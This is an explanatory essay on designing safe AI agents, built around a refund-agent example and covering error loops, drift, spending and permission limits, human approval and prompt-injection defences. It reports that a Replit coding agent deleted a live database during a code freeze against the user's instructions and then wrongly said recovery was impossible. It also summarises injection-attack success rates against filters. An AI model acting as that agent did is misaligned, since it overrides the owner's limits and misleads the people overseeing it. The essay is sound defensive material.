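# Safe architecture for AI agents: managing feedback loops and detecting misuse, drift and fragility

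## What an AI agent is made of and how it can go wrong in use

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one, whereas an agent fixing a failing program opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Each result becomes input for the next choice, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

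Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, describe the move from chatbots to agents as a move from consultation to delegation, in which people hand over work instead of asking for advice. The boundary between chatbots and agents is blurred because both can use tools. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, used at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT.

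Most companies are still at an early stage with agents. Inc. Russia reports on a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, in which about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Another 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a small number. Customer support was among the first areas where firms scaled up.

When agents work well, they can now run for a long time. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the marketing company Monks, says that coding agents have worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. This is a company's claim about its own systems, and figures from OpenAI are more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting agents that ran in parallel. Yet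 people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The report's November update estimates that agents complete 35% of tasks of that size on their own, up from 13% in March.

### The parts and who controls them

The *model* takes in text and produces text, but by itself it changes nothing in the world. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the ordinary software around the model that sends it text, reads the answer and carries out the action specified in the answer. In ITWeb's *Bloody agents*, David Pretorius of the software company SAS compares the model to a vehicle's engine and the harness to its steering, brakes and seatbelts.

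A *tool* is any function that the scaffold makes available to the model, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a *tool call*, a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use, which the scaffold then executes or blocks. Much of safe design concerns what the scaffold does between receiving a request and executing it.

The *context window* is the limited amount of text that the model can use at one step. It holds the standing instructions, the user's messages and the results so far. When a long run no longer fits, the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary (compaction). *Memory* is information that the scaffold stores outside the window and retrieves in later steps or later runs. Without memory, an agent starts each run with no information from the previous one.

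Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, a paper on a system that corrects misbehaving coding agents at Meta, write the loop down formally. In slightly simplified notation, the record after step t is

Hₜ = (u₁, a₁, c₁, o₁, a₂, c₂, o₂, …, aₜ, cₜ, oₜ)

where u is a message from the user, a is the model's written reasoning, c is a tool call and o is the result that comes back. Further user messages can enter at any step. This record is the *trajectory*. The next reasoning and the next tool call then follow from

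(aₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) ~ f( · | Hₜ, uₜ₊₁, m)

where m stands for the standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The sign ~ means that the model draws its output from a range of likely ones, so the same record can lead to different actions on different days. The scaffold executes cₜ₊₁, appends the result to H, and the loop begins again. Everything the agent has done so far sits to the right of the bar, among the inputs, with its errors included.

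Different people usually control these parts. The *developer* trains the model and decides when a new version replaces it. The *operator*, the organisation that configures and runs the agent, writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, sets the permissions and keeps the memory. The *user* writes the messages and often supplies documents. One company may fill all of these roles, but a shop that rents a model over the internet is only the operator. It controls the software between the model and its customers, but it cannot look inside the model, retrain it or choose what its customers write.

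Operators seem to have drawn that conclusion too. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Ben Lorica (2026), who writes a newsletter on applied AI, looks at deployments in banks, utilities, retailers and other organisations outside the technology industry. Lorica finds that agents there generally work within clear boundaries, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate the simulations for planning the electrical grid, but engineers check the results and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help draft credit memos, and the bank's staff do the final analysis. Lorica adds that most of the published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

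### One refund request

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent on a rented model. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, search the refund policy, pay a refund and send a reply. A customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her money back. The run that follows takes four steps.

| Step | Reasoning, in short | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
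| 1 | Find the order first | Look up order 48213 | Kettle, €39, delivered 12 days ago, no earlier refund |
| 2 | Check the rule for damaged goods | Search the policy for "damaged on arrival" | Full refund within 30 days of delivery; no photograph necessary under €50; staff decide above €200 |
| 3 | The claim is within the limits | Refund €39 on order 48213 | Payment confirmed |
| 4 | Tell the customer | Send a reply | Message sent |

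The customer's message and these four rows make up the trajectory. When the run ends, the scaffold saves a one-line note to memory: cracked kettle lid, full refund, no photograph. If the kettle had arrived 45 days ago, the same steps should have ended in a refusal.

The agent did everything right here, though nothing in the trajectory establishes that the lid was cracked. The agent took the customer's word because the policy allows that for cheap goods.

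### Four troubles

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a scratched toaster 41 days after delivery, the model gets the date arithmetic wrong, and the shop pays. The scaffold saves a note that a scratched toaster was refunded at 41 days. A week later, someone asks for a refund on a toaster at 38 days. The memory search returns the note, the model treats it as a precedent and approves the refund, and the scaffold saves a second note. The next search finds two precedents for a rule the shop never made. This is a *feedback loop* that amplifies an error. The errors multiply if each wrong note leads on average to more than one further wrong refund, and die out if it leads to fewer than one.

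Loops also occur within a single run, where an agent may repeat a failing action until something stops it. Nanda and colleagues found repetitive loops in 5.2% of about 43,000 sampled trajectories from Meta's coding assistant. One sign they used to identify a loop was the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row.

*Drift* is a lasting change in the agent's behaviour that the operator did not intend. Suppose the shop's agent approved 60% of requests in January and approves 66% in June, though the policy and the customers are the same. With 2,000 requests a week and an average refund of €40, the extra six points cost the shop €4,800 a week. Each refund may still look reasonable on its own, since it may be a borderline case that a clerk could have decided either way. The cause may be a feedback loop of the toaster kind, an edit to the standing instructions, or a new model. Nanda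 and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models in Meta's production traffic. The agent failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of trajectories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, but it got into infinite loops in 2.2% with Sonnet and 3.6% with Opus. Because this was live traffic, the tasks may have differed too. Even so, an operator who switches to a better model should expect some behaviours to get worse.

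(The word has a second use in this literature. What Nanda and colleagues call "specification drift" is any departure from the user's request, even a single one in a single run. A change that builds up over months is a different thing and needs different evidence.)

*Fragility* is the tendency to fail when something changes that should not matter. The shop's database team renames the field "delivered_at" to "delivery_date". A human clerk would hardly notice, but the agent's lookup tool still uses the old name and gets an empty value back. If the tool reports an error and the agent stops, customers are left without answers. It is worse if the tool passes on the empty value and the model infers that the parcel never arrived, because the agent then refunds one delivered order after another as lost in the post. Nanda and colleagues found failed tool calls in 14% of trajectories, counting cases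 where the agent kept sending invalid requests or ignored the failure, but a count of that kind would miss the mistaken refunds because every tool call behind them succeeds.

*Misuse* doesn't require a malfunction. A fraudster finds out that the shop doesn't ask for a photograph for claims under €50, opens several accounts and falsely reports a cracked lid from each. The agent looks up the orders, applies the policy and pays, just as it would for an honest claim. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker plants text in a document or web page, and the agent goes wrong by treating it as an instruction.

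### Why one detector cannot find all four

The weekly approval rate is an obvious thing for the shop to watch. With 2,000 requests a week and a true rate of 60%, chance alone moves the rate by about 1.1 percentage points in a typical week (the standard deviation, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2000)). The renamed field causes a much larger change, visible within hours, because nearly every request suddenly ends in a refund.

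The drift from 60% to 66% is harder to see. Over 24 weeks it averages a quarter of a point a week, which is well within the noise, so an alarm that compares each week with the one before will probably never detect it. But the gap between June and a fixed baseline from January is more than five standard deviations.

A fraudster who sends 20 false claims a week raises the approval rate from 60% to 60.4%, a change so small that a baseline won't help much in detecting it. The agent's behaviour has not changed, so the shop has to look instead for customer accounts that share an address, a payment card or a suspiciously similar story. The toaster loop is just as hard to detect in its first weeks. The shop can identify it by finding a refund that the agent approved after reading a note from one of its own earlier refunds, but only if the shop records which notes the agent used for each decision.

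Detecting a change does not identify its cause. A rising refund rate may mean drift or fraud, or it may mean that the factory has shipped a bad batch of kettles and the agent is working correctly.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that restrictions on an agent matter but can't replace monitoring, because restrictions alone assume that someone predicted the failure. For example, a €200 limit on the shop's refund agent stops one enormous refund but not 20 refunds of €39. This problem has become more pressing because agents increasingly take actions where they used to look things up. By Srikumar and Nguyen's figures, the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

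A *monitor* is a program or model that examines the agent's behaviour and raises an alarm. Any monitor will make mistakes, and three numbers describe them. The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases it flags, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Suppose the shop buys a fraud monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the 2,000 weekly requests, 20 are fraudulent, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 1,980 honest requests, or 99. Its precision is therefore 18 out of 117, or about 15%. If 30% of requests were fraudulent, the same monitor would have a precision of about 89%.

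A published precision figure may not carry over to settings where misuse is rarer. Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80% from their classifiers, but the misbehaviour they were looking for appeared in 29% of trajectories overall. The same standard is much harder to meet for fraud at one request in a hundred. Low precision also tires the people who review the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter. The shop's case is milder, but a clerk who works through all 117 alarms will still spend most of the week on honest customers, who must wait for their money in the meantime.

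## The planning loop: how errors build up and how to stop a runaway run

The refund agent repeated its loop of reasoning, tool call and result four times to settle the claim for the cracked kettle. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in agents that fix software or search the web, where a run can take many more rounds.

Unless the scaffold has a stopping rule of its own, a run lasts until the model reports that it has finished.

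### Ways to arrange the loop

The usual arrangement alternates reasoning and acting, so the model chooses each action after reading the last result. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as ReAct, when researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. This arrangement lets the agent respond to surprises. If the lookup shows that the kettle arrived 45 days ago, the agent can refuse the refund. But nobody can inspect the steps in advance, because the model decides them during the run.

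Alternatively, the model can write out all the steps first, and the agent begins only after the scaffold or a person has checked them. A plan that pays the refund before looking up the policy would be easy to reject at this point. But the model writes the plan before it has seen the order, so "look up the order, check the policy, refund, reply" is the wrong plan for the 45-day kettle unless it includes a branch for late claims or the agent is allowed to revise it.

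An agent can make mistakes in carrying out a plan even when the plan is perfect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, but the models still made mistakes when the task was long enough.

Designers can add self-review to either arrangement by having the model reread its work and look for mistakes before the agent acts or finishes. Self-review is appealing because it takes one extra instruction and no new software, but it helps only if the model finds mistakes it missed the first time.

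### The arithmetic of long runs

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run, a run of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

If a check after every step catches 80% of the errors and the agent repairs every error caught, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to about 82%.

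| Steps | Success without a check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | under 1% | 37% |

The check lets the agent work about five times as long at the same success rate. However, the table leaves out the steps that the agent repeats because the check wrongly rejected them. If the check rejects 5% of correct steps, a run of 100 steps will include about five of these needless repeats.

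The check also helps with short runs when there are many of them. At 99% accuracy per step, about 79 of the shop's 2,000 weekly refund runs would contain a mistake. The check would reduce that to about 16.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step can attempt a task of about 69 steps with a 50% chance of success. At 99.9% accuracy, it can attempt about 693 steps with the same chance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where one of his slides called language models of this type "doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics, because raising accuracy by less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long.

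Both readings depend on assumptions that Sinha and colleagues state: accuracy stays the same throughout the run, errors are independent of one another, and the agent never corrects its own mistakes. An agent that repairs its errors will do better than the formula predicts, and so will one whose errors cluster in a few difficult cases. For example, if half of all runs have no errors and the other half have 98% accuracy per step, the average accuracy is still 99%, but about 57% of runs complete 100 steps without an error. The formula is too optimistic, however, if one error makes the next more likely.

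### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that a model could hardly misunderstand. The model received a dictionary of many five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, answered directly without written reasoning, and its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

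Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To separate the effect of longer text from the effect of past errors, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers and controlled how many were wrong. When all the past answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. When more of them were wrong, accuracy fell further. Length had almost no effect on models with over 200 billion parameters, but past errors still made them less accurate.

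Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They explain that developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good examples for the model to copy.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training on task success weakens the models' tendency to continue the text, and that not seeing their earlier reasoning may help. They also inspected the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

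Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than about six numbers. When models used reasoning and had to be at least 80% accurate, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, so the exact figures matter little for choosing a model today.

Reasoning models can still carry their own errors forward. In the self-conditioning test, a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so a model could score well and still end with the wrong total. Similarly, if the refund agent looks up the wrong order in step 1 and then reasons perfectly, it will apply the policy correctly to the wrong order and pay the wrong amount.

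Some evidence suggests that real agents also get stuck repeating their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that a pattern similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that call for research and tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough because the researchers looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes and could not edit the agents' histories to test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones. An agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it.

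### Loop gain

Engineers describe feedback with a number called the *loop gain*, and a simple version of it works for agents. Let e(t) be the average number of errors in the record at step t that can still mislead the agent. Each of them leads on average to g errors at the next step, counting the original if it remains in force. Let d be the number of fresh errors that arise at each step for other reasons. Then

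e(t+1) = g · e(t) + d

If g is between 0 and 1, the errors settle at the level where as many disappear as arise. Setting e(t+1) equal to e(t) gives that level as d/(1−g). With one new error per hundred steps (d = 0.01), the level is 0.02 when g is 0.5 and 0.1 when g is 0.9.

If g is 1 or more, there is no such level. At g = 1, errors add up steadily and reach an average of 1 after 100 steps. At g = 1.1, the average is about 12 after 50 steps and about 1,380 after 100, though a real run would break down well before that. Better accuracy per step then helps little. Halving d halves the number of errors at any given step, but at g = 1.1 the agent reaches the original number about seven steps later.

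No real agent has a fixed g, since some mistakes matter more than others. An operator can still estimate g roughly by planting a known error in the record and counting the extra errors that follow, as Sinha and colleagues did. For the refund agent, the shop could insert a wrong delivery date and see how many later steps rely on it.

### Which checks reduce the gain

A check that removes a share c of all errors before the next step multiplies both g and d by (1−c). To stop the growth, c must be larger than 1 − 1/g, which is only about 9% for a gain of 1.1 and 50% for a gain of 2. Even a mediocre check can therefore keep a run usable when it would otherwise get steadily worse.

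This holds only if the check has some chance of catching each kind of error. Suppose the agent and the reviewer both misread a clause in the policy in the same way. Then c is zero for that error, so the misreading keeps causing further errors at the old rate, however many other mistakes the reviewer finds.

The best checks are therefore independent of the model's reasoning. A coding agent can run the program's tests, provided that it cannot edit them. Before the shop pays a refund, ordinary code can look up the delivery date in the order database and check that it falls within the 30-day limit. That would have blocked the refund for the scratched toaster at 41 days, regardless of what the model wrote. When a simple calculation can't settle the decision, a second model can review the case from the order and the policy without seeing the agent's reasoning, though the two models may share a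 weakness.

Chen and colleagues explain why checks need to be independent, using the example of summaries that replace older text in a long run. If a summary contains a mistake, the agent bases its next steps on that mistake, so their agreement with the summary is not evidence that it is right. The same problem arises when an agent reviews its own work using the same mistaken summary.

Sinha and colleagues tested self-review on their addition task by telling the model at each turn to check its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra writing used up their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Recalculating a long sum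 is no easier than calculating it the first time, so self-review may work better on tasks where checking is much easier than solving.

Removing past errors from the context worked better. When the researchers kept only the most recent turns, a model that did not reason at length could continue for longer. The addition task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the last total. A refund agent, by contrast, would lose the customer's complaint if it dropped its oldest text. A scaffold can be more selective and replace five failed attempts with one line containing the tool's name, the number of failures and the error message.

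### The $50,000 run

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case from a study of AI risks by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to software services in less than an hour. The loop ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

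*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the incident began. A financial company had set the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a blank where a database entry should be), and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making a burst of paid calls on each attempt. These details are plausible but less certain than the bill, because Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, is retelling Mandiant's case second-hand, and Help Net Security mentions neither the blank entry nor the failed tool.

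The loop gain was at least one, because every failed attempt led to at least one more. If Churchill's account is right, the record didn't change between attempts, so there was no reason for a later attempt to succeed. The average call cost about $3.33, and the agent made at least four calls a second. If a person had noticed the problem after ten minutes, the agent would already have spent over $8,000.

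Churchill concludes that companies need a limit that the software checks before every paid call, because a spending report arrives after the money is gone. He is right about failures this fast. His example is a cap that stops the agent at its 200th call, which at the average price would have kept the bill to about $670. His claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have found the fault is less convincing, since a tester who gave the agent a ledger with a blank entry might well have found it in an afternoon.

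Alerts are still useful for slower failures. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), an earlier report from the same series, recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls and sudden changes in how much text goes into and out of a model. Mandiant has attacks in mind, but an agent stuck in a loop would probably show similar signs.

### A loop with limits

The following pseudocode puts the limits in the scaffold, where the model's output cannot override them. MODEL_PRICE is the maximum cost of one model call, and BUDGET covers the cost of running the agent, not any refunds it pays out.

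```
record = [task]
steps = spent = failures = idle = 0
start = now()

repeat:
    if steps >= MAX_STEPS:              return hand_over("steps")
    if now() - start >= MAX_TIME:       return hand_over("time")
    if spent + MODEL_PRICE > BUDGET:    return hand_over("budget")

    action = ask_model(record)
    steps = steps + 1
    spent = spent + MODEL_PRICE
    if action is "finished":            return check_result(record)
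    if spent + price(action) > BUDGET:  return hand_over("budget")

    result = execute(action, stop after the time left)
    spent = spent + price(action)
    add action and result to record

    if result is a permanent error:     return hand_over("tool error")
    if result is a temporary error:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures > MAX_RETRIES:      return hand_over("tool down")
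        wait 2^failures seconds, plus a random extra
    else: failures = 0

    if result brings progress:          idle = 0
    else:                               idle = idle + 1
    if idle >= MAX_IDLE:                return hand_over("no progress")
```

The order of the lines matters because the scaffold must compare the price of a call with the remaining budget before making the call. The scaffold also puts a time limit on each tool, because a tool that never returns would otherwise prevent the loop from reaching its own time check.

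Retries help only with temporary failures. If a busy database rejects one request in ten at random, three retries reduce the chance that every attempt fails to one in 10,000. If the record contains a blank that the tool cannot handle, every retry will fail too, so the scaffold hands the case over at once. The waits of 2, 4 and 8 seconds give the database time to recover, and the random extra delay keeps 50 agents that failed together from all retrying at the same moment. Retrying a payment needs more care, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through.

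The no-progress test needs a definition of progress. The simplest version looks for the same tool call with the same result several times in a row, but it misses an agent that changes one word in each search. A better version measures the task itself, for example by the number of tests that pass or ledger entries still unresolved. In the refund case, the scaffold can check whether the agent has found the order, found the rule, made the payment and sent the reply.

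Limits on a single run also fail to cap a task's total usage if the scaffold restarts a stopped task with fresh counters, or if the agent can start helper agents with their own budgets. The counters have to cover the whole task, including restarts and helper agents, and the shop needs another limit across all tasks.

### What the limits leave unfinished

Every limit will stop some runs that would have succeeded. Suppose nearly all of the shop's 2,000 weekly refund runs succeed, and that 95% of the successful ones finish within 8 steps and 99% within 12. A limit of 12 steps sends about 20 good runs a week to a clerk, and a limit of 8 sends about 100. At ten minutes each, the clerk's work takes a little over three hours with the limit of 12 and almost 17 with the limit of 8. If a step costs €0.05, the limit of 8 saves only €0.20 on each run that was never going to finish, too little to justify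 the extra clerk time. The accounting agent's calls cost over 60 times as much, so its owner should choose a tighter limit.

A time limit mostly stops runs that are delayed by slow tools. If the order database is slow for a quarter of an hour, every run in progress may reach the limit together, and the clerks receive them all at once. A spending limit is most likely to stop large but legitimate cases, such as a customer who returns 12 items from one order. The no-progress test will stop an agent that is correctly waiting for a bank to confirm a payment, unless the scaffold treats waiting as a separate state with its own time limit. Allowing more retries means fewer cases go to a clerk because of a brief fault, but it keeps the customer waiting longer when the fault persists.

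How well the handover works also depends on when it happens. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents should respond first when a company's software breaks down and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, fears that an agent will instead try to repair something it does not understand and make it worse. The people who arrive later would then have to untangle the original fault and the agent's repairs, perhaps while the agent is still making more of them. Neither has data, but Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising the limits of its ability, which the accounting agent evidently did not do. A scaffold that counts failures can trigger the handover without relying on the agent to recognise those limits.

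The `hand_over` function should therefore stop all further actions before it notifies anyone, and then list what the agent has already done. If the refund agent reaches its limit between the payment and the reply, the customer will have received her €39 but no message. A clerk who sees only that the run stopped may well pay her again.

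## Tool calls and permissions: limiting what a wrong decision can do

Limits on steps and spending keep a run from going on too long, but a four-step run can still do serious harm if one step is a wrong payment. The scaffold must therefore also check each tool call before carrying it out.

### From request to result

To refund the kettle, the model writes a request such as `refund(order=48213, amount=39)`. No money has moved yet. The request then goes through four stages.

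1. *Format check.* The scaffold confirms that a tool called "refund" exists and that both values are numbers. If the model wrote "thirty-nine euros", the scaffold returns an error message and the model can try again.
2. *Permission check.* Ordinary code compares the request with the order database. The order must belong to the customer who is logged in, the delivery must lie within the last 30 days, and the amount must not exceed the price. Above €200, the code sends the case to a clerk.
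3. *Execution.* The scaffold passes the request to the payment service with a credential, a secret key that tells the service who is asking and what they may do. The model never sees the key.
4. *Result.* The scaffold adds the confirmation or the refusal to the record, and the model reads it before choosing its next step.

The format check alone offers little protection, since a refund of €3,900 for a kettle is perfectly well formed.

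Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission system in the company's coding agent. The agent can read and search files without a further check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those edits with their version-control software. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the scaffold stops the agent and prompts a person for a decision.

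### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

Writing "never refund more than the price" in the agent's standing instructions makes an overpayment less likely but can't rule it out. If the agent follows the rule 99.9% of the time, it still breaks it about twice in 2,000 requests. The permission check compares two numbers and blocks every overpayment, whatever the model wrote. A limit on the credential adds protection outside the scaffold, because the payment service will refuse an excessive refund even if the scaffold has a bug.

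In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, lost a database because his rules existed only as instructions. He was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a software development service. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes another of his instructions, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

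The deletion went through anyway, so evidently no software check enforced these rules. The database would have rejected the command if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete. If the agent had worked on a copy of the data, the live database would have survived. Requiring the agent to show changes first was a form of human approval, but the agent could act without waiting for it.

Lemkin had a way to undo the damage. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, but the agent told him that recovery was impossible, and he seems to have believed it. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. An operator should know how to restore the system without asking the agent, because an agent that has taken a wrong action may also be wrong about whether it can undo it.

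### Limits for the refund agent

Every part of a system should get only the access its task requires, a rule security engineers call *least privilege*. The refund agent's payment key should only be able to return money for an existing order to the card that paid for it. The lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends a similar limit for customer-service agents, because a customer might otherwise persuade the agent to return somebody else's order.

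Tools should be read-only unless the task requires more. Two of the agent's four tools, the order lookup and the policy search, only read data. If their database account is also read-only, a mistaken lookup may return the wrong order but cannot change it.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that keeps a program from reaching the rest of the system. The refund agent runs no code, so the shop needs a sandbox mainly for testing, with a copy of the order database and a payment service that moves no real money. If the shop later lets the agent open customers' attachments, the software that reads them should run in a sandbox without a network connection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even inside a sandbox, an agent analysing a database can reveal private data in its answers.

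A spending cap on refunds is separate from the budget for running the agent. The shop normally pays about 1,200 refunds a week at €40 each, or about €6,900 a day, so a daily cap of €10,000 leaves room for busy days. If a fault made the agent pay €40 every second, the cap would stop it after about four minutes. The cap hardly helps with the renamed delivery field, which makes the agent approve nearly every request. Refunds then rise to about €11,400 a day, so the agent takes about 21 hours to reach the cap.

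Holding each payment for 24 hours would help more. If the shop notices the fault at noon, it can cancel all the refunds from that morning. But honest customers wait a day longer for their money, and the shop still has to explain the cancellations to everyone it has already promised a refund.

### How carefully people approve

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people see many requests, because they stop reading them. Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was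 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. People protecting their own databases might also read more carefully than these testers, who worked in a test environment. But the test environment doesn't obviously explain why the testers became less careful as a session went on.

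In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone further than the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. If a clerk at the shop had to approve all 1,200 weekly refunds and became as inattentive as the testers were late in a session, she would catch one wrong refund in 20. If only refunds over €200 needed approval, and those were 3% of the total, she would get 36 a week, about seven each working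 day, and would have time to read them.

The approver's screen should show the order and the policy as they stand in the database, because a confident summary by the agent could mislead her. Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from its classifier for the same reason. Her approval should also cover only the order and amount on the screen, so the agent can't reuse it for another payment.

### Prompt injection

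An attacker can also cause wrong decisions by planting text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the shop's rules, the customer's message and the tool results together as text, and cannot reliably identify which parts it should obey. For the refund agent, the planted text could be in a courier's delivery note or an attached invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also use the term for instructions that a customer types directly into the chat.

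Developers can train models to ignore such text, mark outside text as untrusted, or filter it before the model reads it. These defences make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against fixed attacks and against attacks that a program kept rewriting based on what had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed so much harmless text that the agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks.

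The risk also depends on how specific the user's request is. Against PIGuard, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 54% of cases where the user told the agent to take its tasks from outside text ("do everything on my to-do list"), and in 17% of cases where the request specified the action and its details.

Newer models are harder to attack. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the classifier switched on. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable review mode, was 5.8%. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the uncertainty here is larger because the attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. Even a small success rate matters, because an attacker who can send thousands of messages may need only one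 to succeed.

### Separating instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore look for designs that stay safe even when an attack on the model succeeds. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that move towards this goal.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
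| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never reads their results | "Where is my parcel?" produces a tracking link |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | A delivery note cannot add a second refund |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models read one document each and return a narrow answer | Each attachment gets a yes or no: is it an invoice? |
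| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The planning model passes on the complaint without seeing its contents |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, and ordinary software runs it | The program looks up the order, checks the rule and pays |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once it is no longer necessary | The model writes the reply from the decision alone |

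All six restrict what the agent can do, but some leave gaps. For example, if an assistant's fixed plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the boss, text planted in the calendar can still change what the email says, though it cannot add another email.

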